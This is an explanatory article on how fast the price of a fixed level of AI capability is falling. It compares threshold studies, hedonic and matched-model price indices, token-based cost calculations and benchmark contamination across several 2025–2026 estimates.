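# Falling inference prices and the cost of a fixed level of AI capability

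## Tokens, prices and what it means to hold capability fixed

The inference price of an AI model is what a customer pays to run it, and the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling fast. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, at an average cost of about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Both prices are estimates from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI.

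That pair is an extreme one. Roodman and Bye report an average rate of 13-fold a year, while Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of only about 40% a year for text and code models between January 2025 and July 2026. They disagree partly about which price to follow, so the units and definitions come first.

### Tokens and list prices

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The developer pays for a training run once, but whoever operates the model pays for inference with every request.

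Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Prices are usually quoted per million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Two models can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens, so the same price per token can mean different prices per page.

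Most of the prices that researchers track are for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Customers pay by use, with separate rates for input tokens, which they send, and output tokens, which the model generates. A third rate applies to cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and for which the provider can reuse stored intermediate results. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 100 times the cached rate.

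Reasoning models add a complication because they generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, often far more than the answer itself contains. Customers pay for these tokens at the output rate, even though they don't appear in the answer.

These are list prices, the publicly posted rates before discounts, and a single model can have several. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard rates on its cheapest terms, at twice the standard rates in a fast mode and at three times in a still faster one, so a million output tokens could cost $20 or $120. Large customers also negotiate discounts that are mostly not public. Zhu points out that if those discounts have grown, the prices buyers pay have fallen faster than list prices.

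Researchers usually need one price per model, and the result depends on how they combine the input and output prices. Zhu uses a weighted average of three parts input to one part output. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the two prices. GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output when OpenAI released it in 2023. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the price fell 2.3-fold on Zhu's weights, from $37.50 to $16, and 1.9-fold on the simple sum, from $90 to $48.

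Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Any company with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model and sell access to it, so the original developer has no monopoly on its price. The strongest open-weight models now sell at prices close to those of closed ones. In October, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the Chinese company Moonshot had priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights within two weeks.

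### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Buyers want finished work, and the cost of a task follows from an identity:

**cost of a task = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)**

OpenAI computes its enterprise customers' token charges with this formula. Suppose a request to GPT-6.2 Astra contains 2,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache, and the model generates 3,000 tokens in reply. The new input costs 1.6 cents, the cached input 2 cents and the reply 12 cents, for a total of about 16 cents. Without the cache, the same request would cost about 54 cents.

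Which charge is largest depends on the task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, spent $2,407 running its benchmark suite on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a breakdown reproduced by Willison. Reasoning tokens cost $815, visible output $313, writing text into the cache (for which some providers charge a separate fee) $897, reading it back $264, and fresh input $118. Coding agents have a different cost profile because they reread the whole conversation at every step. The blogger Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of such agents' token expenditure, and infers that a 75% cut in one model's cache-read price lowered the cost of using it by 70% to 75%. The 96% to 99% figure is more plausible as a share of tokens than as a share of dollars. At that model's earlier prices ($10 for input,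 $50 for output, $1 for cache reads), an agent whose tokens were 98% cache reads, 1% fresh input and 1% output would still spend nearly a third of its money on output, so the cut would reduce its total cost by a little under half.

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, because the bill also depends on the number of tokens used. For example, an old model might charge $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Answering a 1,000-token question with 1,000 tokens of output would cost 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 cents. If its successor halved both prices, to $1 and $5, but used 3,600 tokens of reasoning before writing an answer of the same length, the bill would be 0.1 + 2.3 = 2.4 cents, twice as much as before.

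Models with the same list price can cost different amounts to use. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all had the same list price for short prompts, $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. In the Artificial Analysis figures that Willison shows, Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached almost the same overall score at the same nominal reasoning setting, but Ember cost about 12 cents per task and Haiku 5.5 about 25 cents. The costs differ because the models use different numbers of tokens and have different rates for cached and very long input. Chen and colleagues compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 21.8% of comparisons.

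A second identity sits underneath the first:

**price of a token = cost of producing it + margin**

A price is the cost of production plus the provider's margin. The cost of production depends on hardware, electricity and the efficiency of the software and the model. The margin can be negative if investors are subsidising the service. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, Willison reported that day that the company credited engineering improvements that another of its models had helped to make. Woolf observes that at the old price Luna would have compared badly with a rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Cheaper production, a thinner margin or both could explain the cut, and outsiders cannot tell which from the price alone. The cause is clearer for Gemini 4 Argon. Google launched it at $2 and $10 and announced in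 advance that both prices would double on 1 December 2026. Production costs are unlikely to double on a date set in advance, so the increase is almost certainly margin.

### One model, one capability, or the best model

"The price of AI" can mean at least three things, and they have moved very differently.

One is the price of a single model over time. Luna's 80% cut is an example, though such cuts were rare in the preceding year and a half. Zhu compares each model only with its own earlier price and finds that prices fell about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Most of the 2026 price cuts in Woolf's timeline came after that period, so the figure probably understates how often providers now reprice existing models.

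The price of a fixed capability is a different quantity. It is the cost, at each date, of getting a set level of performance from any model on sale. The GPQA Diamond figures at the start are of this type. This price can fall sharply even if no model's own price changes, because buyers can switch to a newly released model. Zhu gives an invented example in which three models are released in turn, each twice as capable as the last and slightly cheaper, and each model's price falls slowly after launch. Tracking individual models would show only those slow declines, but the price per unit of capability falls by more than three-quarters by the time the third model is released. In the real data, the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year, and Zhu's 40% annual decline came entirely from those models becoming more capable.

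The price of the best model available has not fallen steadily. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $14 for GPT-5.2, which Chen and colleagues counted among the frontier models in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra then cost $50 when it came out that September, and GPT-6.2 Astra brought the price down to $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest generally available model, also lists a price of $40, down from $50 for the previous version. A buyer who always wants the best model has seen the output price fall by a third in about three and a half years, for a far better product. Reports that AI is becoming drastically cheaper and complaints that the leading models are still expensive can therefore both be right.

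In practice, holding capability fixed means choosing a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. The score fixes performance on those questions and very little else. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the earlier model on a science exam, but the two may not be equally good at drafting a contract or finding a fault in a large program. The score also does not hold speed constant, although customers pay for speed. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

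If test questions leak into the text that developers use for training, a problem called contamination, later models score higher without being more capable, and the price of a fixed level of capability appears to fall faster than it does. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the index's capability scale and found patterns consistent with contamination in six. Benchmark scores can also understate the price decline, because a newer model that ties an older one may be better at things the benchmark leaves out, such as handling long documents.

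### Converting between rates of decline

Authors state the same decline in several ways. Let F be the factor by which a price is divided in twelve months. If the fall is steady, a price that starts at P is P / F^(t/12) after t months, and the other measures follow from that:

- percentage fall per year = 1 − 1/F
- log rate = ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm
- halving time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln F

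The halving time comes from setting P / F^(t/12) equal to P/2 and solving for t. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the percentage fall is 1 − 1/13, or 92%, the log rate is 2.56, and the price halves about every 3.2 months.

| Decline | F | Fall per year | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, each model against its own earlier price | 1.07 | 7% | 0.07 | almost 10 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 1.67 | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
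| 2-fold a year | 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 10-fold a year | 10 | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 92% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| 100-fold a year | 100 | 99% | 4.61 | 1.8 months |

Percentages are a poor guide to fast price declines because they bunch up near 100. A fall of 99% a year leaves a price one-tenth as high as a fall of 90% does. Log rates are less familiar, but they add, so a decline can be split among its causes. If cheaper hardware alone would divide a price by 1.5 and better software alone would divide it by 2, together they would divide it by 3, and ln 1.5 + ln 2 = ln 3.

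A price that falls R-fold in m months falls R^(12/m)-fold in a year at the same rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the Epoch AI average as a 47% fall each quarter, which leaves 53% of the price after three months and about 8% after twelve, a roughly 13-fold drop. The 725-fold drop on GPQA Diamond over 18 months is about 80-fold a year.

Annualising assumes a steady pace, but prices in this market move in jumps. Luna's 80% cut was a five-fold drop in a single day. Treating that as one month's progress and compounding it for a year would imply a decline of more than 240 million-fold. Rates measured over longer windows are less distorted, but still affected, since February and September 2025 alone account for half of the cumulative change in Zhu's capability-adjusted index.

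## The falling price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score

Most estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper come from the threshold method. A researcher chooses a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model on sale at each date that reaches that score, and fits an exponential curve to the prices.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues applied the method to six benchmarks for Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One of their thresholds is 33% on GPQA Diamond, the score of the original GPT-4 (guessing would give about 25%). GPT-4 set the first price. After that, a model entered the series only if it scored at least 33% and cost less than every qualifying model before it:

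| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

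**ln(price) = a − b × t**

Here t is time in years and b is the log rate. For these six models b is about 3.7, so the price fell about 40-fold a year.

The fitted curve is much smoother than the prices. Claude 3 Haiku lowered the price 12-fold in one week, but after Gemini 1.5 Flash the price hardly changed for seven months. Fitting only the first five models, ending in May 2024, gives a decline of about 75-fold a year.

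### Early estimates

The best-known early figure, a 10-fold fall in price each year, comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller compared the prices of models that reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly accessible model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall. At a score of 83%, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

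The two thresholds give similar results, but the data are limited. Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers could have trained their models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose.

Cottier and colleagues covered more developers and more kinds of test, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest decline matches their series for models that score at least 71%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The lowest price for that score fell from $3.25 in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, which is 27-fold in 18 months, or 9-fold a year.

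The 900-fold figure matches Cottier and colleagues' series for 53% on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o's score, and is much less reliable. The series covers only four models over seven months, and the last, Microsoft's Phi 4, cost one-eighteenth as much as the one before. Phi 4 scored exactly 53%, so raising the threshold to 56% excludes it and lowers the rate to about 250-fold a year. That three-point difference could be chance, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that the fastest declines were all from the most recent year and might not persist.

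The starting point can also distort the measured decline, because each threshold is the score of a particular model and the series begins on the day that model came out. The model may have no rival at that level yet, which lets its developer charge more. Prices then fall as competitors catch up, often with much smaller models. A study that mostly follows newly reached scores will therefore find faster declines than one that follows old ones, even if both measure every price correctly.

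Old thresholds can also become too low to constrain the choice of model. From July 2024, the cheapest models that met GPT-3's score of 44% on MMLU scored between 64% and 75%, so the series was following roughly the lowest price of any model on sale. A similar problem occurs at the top of saturated benchmarks, on which most models get nearly everything right. These benchmarks can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, and they leave no room for a higher threshold.

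### Counting the tokens as well

Both Appenzeller and Cottier et al. tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) instead measured the cost of running the whole benchmark.

They recovered each model's lowest input and output prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it. They counted each new price for a model as a separate data point. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 points from 93 models. They did the same for mock papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 points from 19 models.

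Gundlach and colleagues pooled all the scores on a benchmark in one regression:

**ln(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error**

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. This method uses far more models than a single threshold does, but it assumes the price falls at the same rate at every score.

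Their main results cover only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost (the cost-performance frontier). The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

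A factor below 1 means that the price rose. The evidence for a large decline is good in science and mathematics, but the SWE-bench Verified figure is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no decline.

Prices fell faster on the frontier than across all models, by a factor of 1.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often optimise for things these benchmarks don't capture, such as speed. Selection probably contributes too, because an expensive new model is dropped from the frontier sample unless it scores higher than its predecessors, while a cheap one is kept. Even if new models were no cheaper on average, the cheapest of a growing number would tend to get cheaper. Buyers who can switch freely do benefit from that saving, but it overstates how much the typical model has improved. Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases, which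 mostly occurred when cheap providers stopped hosting old models. A customer who still depended on one of those models would have paid more.

When they split GPQA Diamond into bands of scores and followed the cheapest models in each, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest, so a single rate seems a poor assumption. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have gained more from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The highest band also contains the newest capabilities, so its faster fall may partly be due to tracking prices from soon after a model first reached those scores.

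Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their overall rates are so much lower than those of Cottier and colleagues:

- They counted the extra tokens that recent models use.
- Their data begin in April 2024, so they miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The last of these should reduce the influence of a single release like Phi 4, but it doesn't remove the differences between benchmarks, even within one subject. Erol and colleagues (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

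### Coding tasks

WeirdML provides more evidence on programming than SWE-bench Verified does. It has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. For each one, a model writes code, sees the results and revises its work over five rounds. In the summer of 2025, the benchmark's developer ran nearly every major model available through an API, going back to GPT-4, and recorded what each cost. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could match its score for about $0.0014 a task, roughly 430 times less.

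The developer then found the cheapest model at each five-point step in accuracy from 5% to 55%, and pooled the prices. In the headline estimate, which allows for error in both price and date, the cost of a given score halved every two months, a fall of about 65-fold a year. The estimate depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted, because the points are widely scattered. Ordinary least squares, which treats the scatter as error in the price, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or about 33-fold a year. Treating it as error in the date gives 1.7 months, or about 145-fold. The 33-fold figure is the right one to compare with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because their regression also treats the scatter as error in the price.

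Even 33-fold may be somewhat high. The developer used 2025 prices for models released as far back as 2023. This matters little for closed models, whose prices rarely change, but open-weight models may have cost more to run when they were new. The error is limited because open-weight models only had a large effect on the results from 2025 onwards. The price trend for each accuracy level also starts with the first model to reach it, so the results include the rapid declines that follow a new release.

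Aider Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, has 225 exercises in six languages. The cost of reaching a given score on it halved every 2.4 months, as estimated by ordinary least squares, which is almost the same rate as on WeirdML. However, the data go back only about a year and lack many of the small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

The broadest recent threshold study is the source of Roodman's 13-fold average. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, with data from 2023 onwards.

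A reasoning model has no single cost per question, because it can reason for longer, which costs more and often raises its score. According to 虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a curve of cost against performance for each model, then taking the lowest cost at each score across all the curves. An expensive model on a small reasoning budget can therefore compete with a cheap model on a large one.

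Roodman and Bye report that prices fell faster for mathematics, at 50% to 52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year), than for games, at 39% to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year). Their overall average of 47% a quarter (13-fold a year) is well within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME and just above their interval for GPQA Diamond. The two studies, which both count tokens, roughly agree, although Roodman and Bye's figures include the price cuts of 2026 and Gundlach and colleagues' data end before them.

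On particular tests, the price of a given score fell in steps. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, so a measurement taken that spring would have shown almost no progress.

The study's best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025. TechSpot repeats the name, as does Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on that day and did not release o3 until April, so the example is probably about o3-mini. If it is about o3, the 725-fold fall took two and a half months less, and the annual rate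 is about twice the 80-fold that the January date implies.

The size of the decline also depends on the end date. Eighteen months from 31 January 2025 is 31 July 2026, the day after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The $0.0004 figure probably includes that cut. If it does, the decline two days earlier would have been only 145-fold.

### Why the decline slows with age

Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, which may be the study's most useful result for anyone planning around them. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe the later decline as half as fast, which is right for the percentages, but in log terms it is only a little over a third as fast.

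If the log rate slows steadily between those two points, a task that costs $1 when a model can first do it would cost about 2.7 cents after one year, a 37-fold fall, and 0.3 cents after two, a further 9-fold fall. Applying the 13-fold average to both years would give prices that are too high, at 7.7 cents and 0.6 cents. For a capability that is already two years old, the same average would overstate the savings still to come.

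Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. But the price decline would also slow if costs were easy to cut at first and harder to cut later, so the slowdown alone can't show how much of the early decline came from shrinking profit margins.

Prices for new capabilities can fall very steeply over short periods. In August 2026, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the software company CatalystNeuro, tracked the cost of a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines nine tests. The cost per task fell from $1.22 in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months that includes the 80% price cut to Luna. That pace would produce a drop of more than 3,000-fold in a year, but CatalystNeuro estimates that the drop over the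 previous twelve months was about 30-fold.

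## Price indices for the whole market, and why the estimates disagree

The threshold method follows one cheap model at a time. A statistical agency needs a price index for the whole market so it can work out how much of the growth in AI spending comes from customers buying more. If spending doubles while prices halve, customers are buying four times as much. Agencies have two standard ways to build such an index, and the two can give very different results from the same prices.

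### Two indices from three invented models

Suppose two models are on sale in January. By July neither has changed its price, but a third has come out that is better than both and cheaper than one of them.

| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | not yet on sale | $2 |

A matched-model index compares each model only with its own earlier price. A and B cost the same in July as in January, so the index doesn't change. C has no January price, so it enters the comparison only in the next round, when the agency compares its new price with its July price. If C still costs $2, the index again doesn't change. The index therefore never reflects that $2 now buys a better model than $4 used to.

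A hedonic index uses a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of time:

**ln(price) = a + b × capability + month effect**

The month effect is the difference in price between months for models of the same capability. Fitting the equation to the five prices in the table by least squares gives b = 0.55 and a July effect of −0.28, or a 24% fall in price. The month effect equals the change in the average log price minus b times the change in average capability. The average log price is the same in both months, and average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, so the effect is 0 − 0.55 × 0.5 = −0.28.

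The threshold method would give a third estimate, a fall of 50%, because the cheapest model at least as capable as B cost $4 in January and $2 in July. The hedonic index falls by less because the regression still includes A and B at their old prices, whether or not anyone still buys them.

The choice of index matters for official statistics. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index with matched models and makes no hedonic adjustment. A matched-model index can understate price declines. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), whom Zhu cites, found that one for microprocessors did so once the posted prices of existing chips stopped falling much.

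### A hedonic index for AI services

Zhu built both kinds of index for text and code models, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The prices run from February 2024 to August 2026, and nearly all come from archived web pages.

The capability scores also had to come from somewhere. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single number for each of 782 models:

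**logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error**

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination. Greater difficulty lowers every model's score, and greater discrimination widens the gap between strong and weak models. Fitting all the scores together puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models serve as anchors that link the generations.

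The main comparisons use the 496 models with both a price and a usable capability estimate. Zhu ran the hedonic regression in overlapping 13-month windows and chained the last monthly change from each, so that the price of extra capability could vary over time. If the capability estimates are exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

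From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index that Zhu specified before estimation fell 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). As with the invented models, the whole decline in the hedonic index came from new capability, which lowered it by 0.58 a year while the average log price rose 0.07.

The index fell in steps when new models arrived. The three largest drops came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, in May, with GPT-4.1 mini and nano, and in September, with GPT-5 mini and nano. In each of those months, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.2%. Between January and December 2025, the index fell 0.81 in logs, or 56%. It then rose 0.05 in the first seven months of 2026, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28, so there is no evidence that it declined. Starting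 one month later, after the February drop, lowers the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43 in logs. Because the decline came in so few large steps, the 40% figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

The first version of the paper gave a faster decline, 0.73 a year, because its data ran to August 2026. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages instead of the archive, which changed almost the entire set of listings. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. Dropping August therefore seems right, although Zhu acknowledges deciding to do so after seeing its effect on the index.

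### Measurement error and contaminated benchmarks

The capability numbers are estimates, and the measured price decline depends on how the regression handles their errors. Zhu tried three approaches, each once with all ten anchor benchmarks and once without six that showed signs of contamination. The table gives the annual fall in price in logs, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means the price rose.

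| Treatment of capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible values (pre-specified) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards a typical value | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates of the annual decline run from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29% to 59% a year. With all ten anchors, the pre-specified method gives the slowest decline because it draws each model's capability at random from the values consistent with its benchmark scores, without using its price. This weakens the estimated relationship between capability and price and makes b too small, so improvements in capability count for less. Treating the capability estimates as exact avoids that bias but ignores their error.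 Zhu does not know which treatment is correct.

The contamination test checks whether models released in different years score differently on a benchmark, after allowing for their overall capability. If developers trained later models on a benchmark's questions, those models should do better on it than their other scores predict. The six anchors that failed were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. GPQA Diamond is also the source of the 725-fold price drop that Roodman and Bye use as their main example.

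Removing the six hardly changes the ranking of the models, and the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.998. But the annual decline falls by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38 if the estimates are taken as exact, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with the correction that pulls uncertain estimates towards a typical value. Under the pre-specified method, the decline falls by 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

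An index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because the regression uses the distances between models. Suppose a better test put B's capability at 1.2 instead of 2 in the invented market. The order would still be A, B, C, but capability would explain much less of the difference in price, and the measured decline would shrink from 24% to 7%. Removing the suspect benchmarks from Zhu's data has a similar effect. The models on sale still improve by about as much, but the estimated value of each unit of improvement halves.

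The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, however. The test can't prove contamination, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions. Some of the change may also come from the different subjects covered. The four remaining anchors cover competition mathematics, machine-learning code and long software tasks, while most of the six removed test general knowledge, science or common sense.

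Contamination affects threshold studies differently, because a single score can distort the result even though the distances between models don't matter. If one small, cheap model passes the threshold only because it trained on the test questions, its price becomes the price for the whole series, no matter how many uncontaminated scores the study includes.

### Cost per completed task

A per-token index leaves out changes in the number of tokens a task takes. Zhu tried to correct for this by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then running the same regression. The three versions of the resulting index range from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. The data therefore don't establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell.

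The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so two-thirds of the observations combine an older price with a later token count. In the new version of the paper, Zhu withdraws the per-task result reported in the first.

These data also can't test Epoch AI's finding of a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given score, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost-performance frontier.

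### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes the other main index of this type, which covers image and audio models as well as text. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) reported that quality-adjusted AI prices had fallen by about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the fall about 58% a year (0.88 in logs). André and colleagues also found that each month, better or cheaper models replaced about 30% of those with the best trade-off between price and performance, which helps explain why an index that follows only existing models would miss so much.

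The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* has a more recent figure for text models alone. Their quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly 50% a year. This is within the range of Zhu's estimates and covers a longer period. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI could rise even as this index falls.

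The OECD figure uses a model's average price across all the cloud companies that offer it and its average quality over several benchmarks, according to *AIKoD data*, the OECD's note on the method. The price formula also adjusts for reasoning tokens. As written, it multiplies the output price by the share of output tokens that appear in the final answer, which would make reasoning models look cheaper, so the intended factor is presumably the inverse.

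### From 40% a year to 13-fold a year

Zhu's main estimate is 0.51 a year in logs, and Roodman and Bye's is 2.56, about five times as large. Much of the difference seems to come from which models and levels of capability each study follows.

The hedonic index gives every listing equal weight. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, the price fell to one fifth of its previous level in any threshold series where Luna set the price. In an index of 295 listings, Zhu's count for July 2026, the same cut lowers the average log price by about 0.005, which corresponds to a price drop of about half a percent.

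Following only the cheapest models in Zhu's data still leaves a large gap. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 0.46 a year, slightly less than the main index. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 0.84, far below 2.56. Both thresholds are fairly low, since half of the models on sale in January 2025 had already passed the first and a quarter had passed the second. Roodman and Bye also track the price of a given score from soon after a model first reaches it, when prices fall fastest.

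Hedonic prices seem to have fallen much faster for popular models than for the average listing. Zhu had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. In 2025, the hedonic price of these models fell at a rate of 7-fold a year (1.94 in logs). Weighting each model by the tokens it processed raised this to about 22-fold (3.07 in logs). The intervals are wide, at 3- to 16-fold and 5- to 58-fold, and the data cover one marketplace in one year. Still, this is the best evidence that a hedonic index can fall as fast as the threshold estimates when it covers the models people use.

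It is harder to tell whether measuring the price per task instead of per token makes the decline look faster or slower. Accounting for the number of tokens each task uses usually makes it look slower, as it did for Gundlach and colleagues. But Roodman and Bye also choose the cheapest reasoning setting that reaches each score. A strong new model may need very little reasoning to match an old score, and a per-token index leaves out that saving.

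The estimates also cover different periods. Roodman's start in 2023 and include the price cuts of summer 2026, while seven of the 18 monthly changes in Zhu's index fall in the flat period just before those cuts. Zhu's capability scale also uses a much wider set of benchmarks than the five that Roodman and Bye use. Neither study calculates both figures for the same models, months and tests, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much each difference contributes.

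The estimates are answers to different questions:

| Estimate | Annual fall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | 7% | How much less does a customer pay per token by staying with the same model? |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% (29% to 59% across methods) | How has the typical list price per token changed for a given capability? |
| OECD, text models | about 50% | How has that typical price changed since the start of 2024, on a different measure of quality? |
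| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | about 5- to 10-fold | How has the cost of running a whole benchmark changed among the best-value models with a given score? |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | What is the least a buyer can pay for a given score, with a free choice of model and reasoning setting? |

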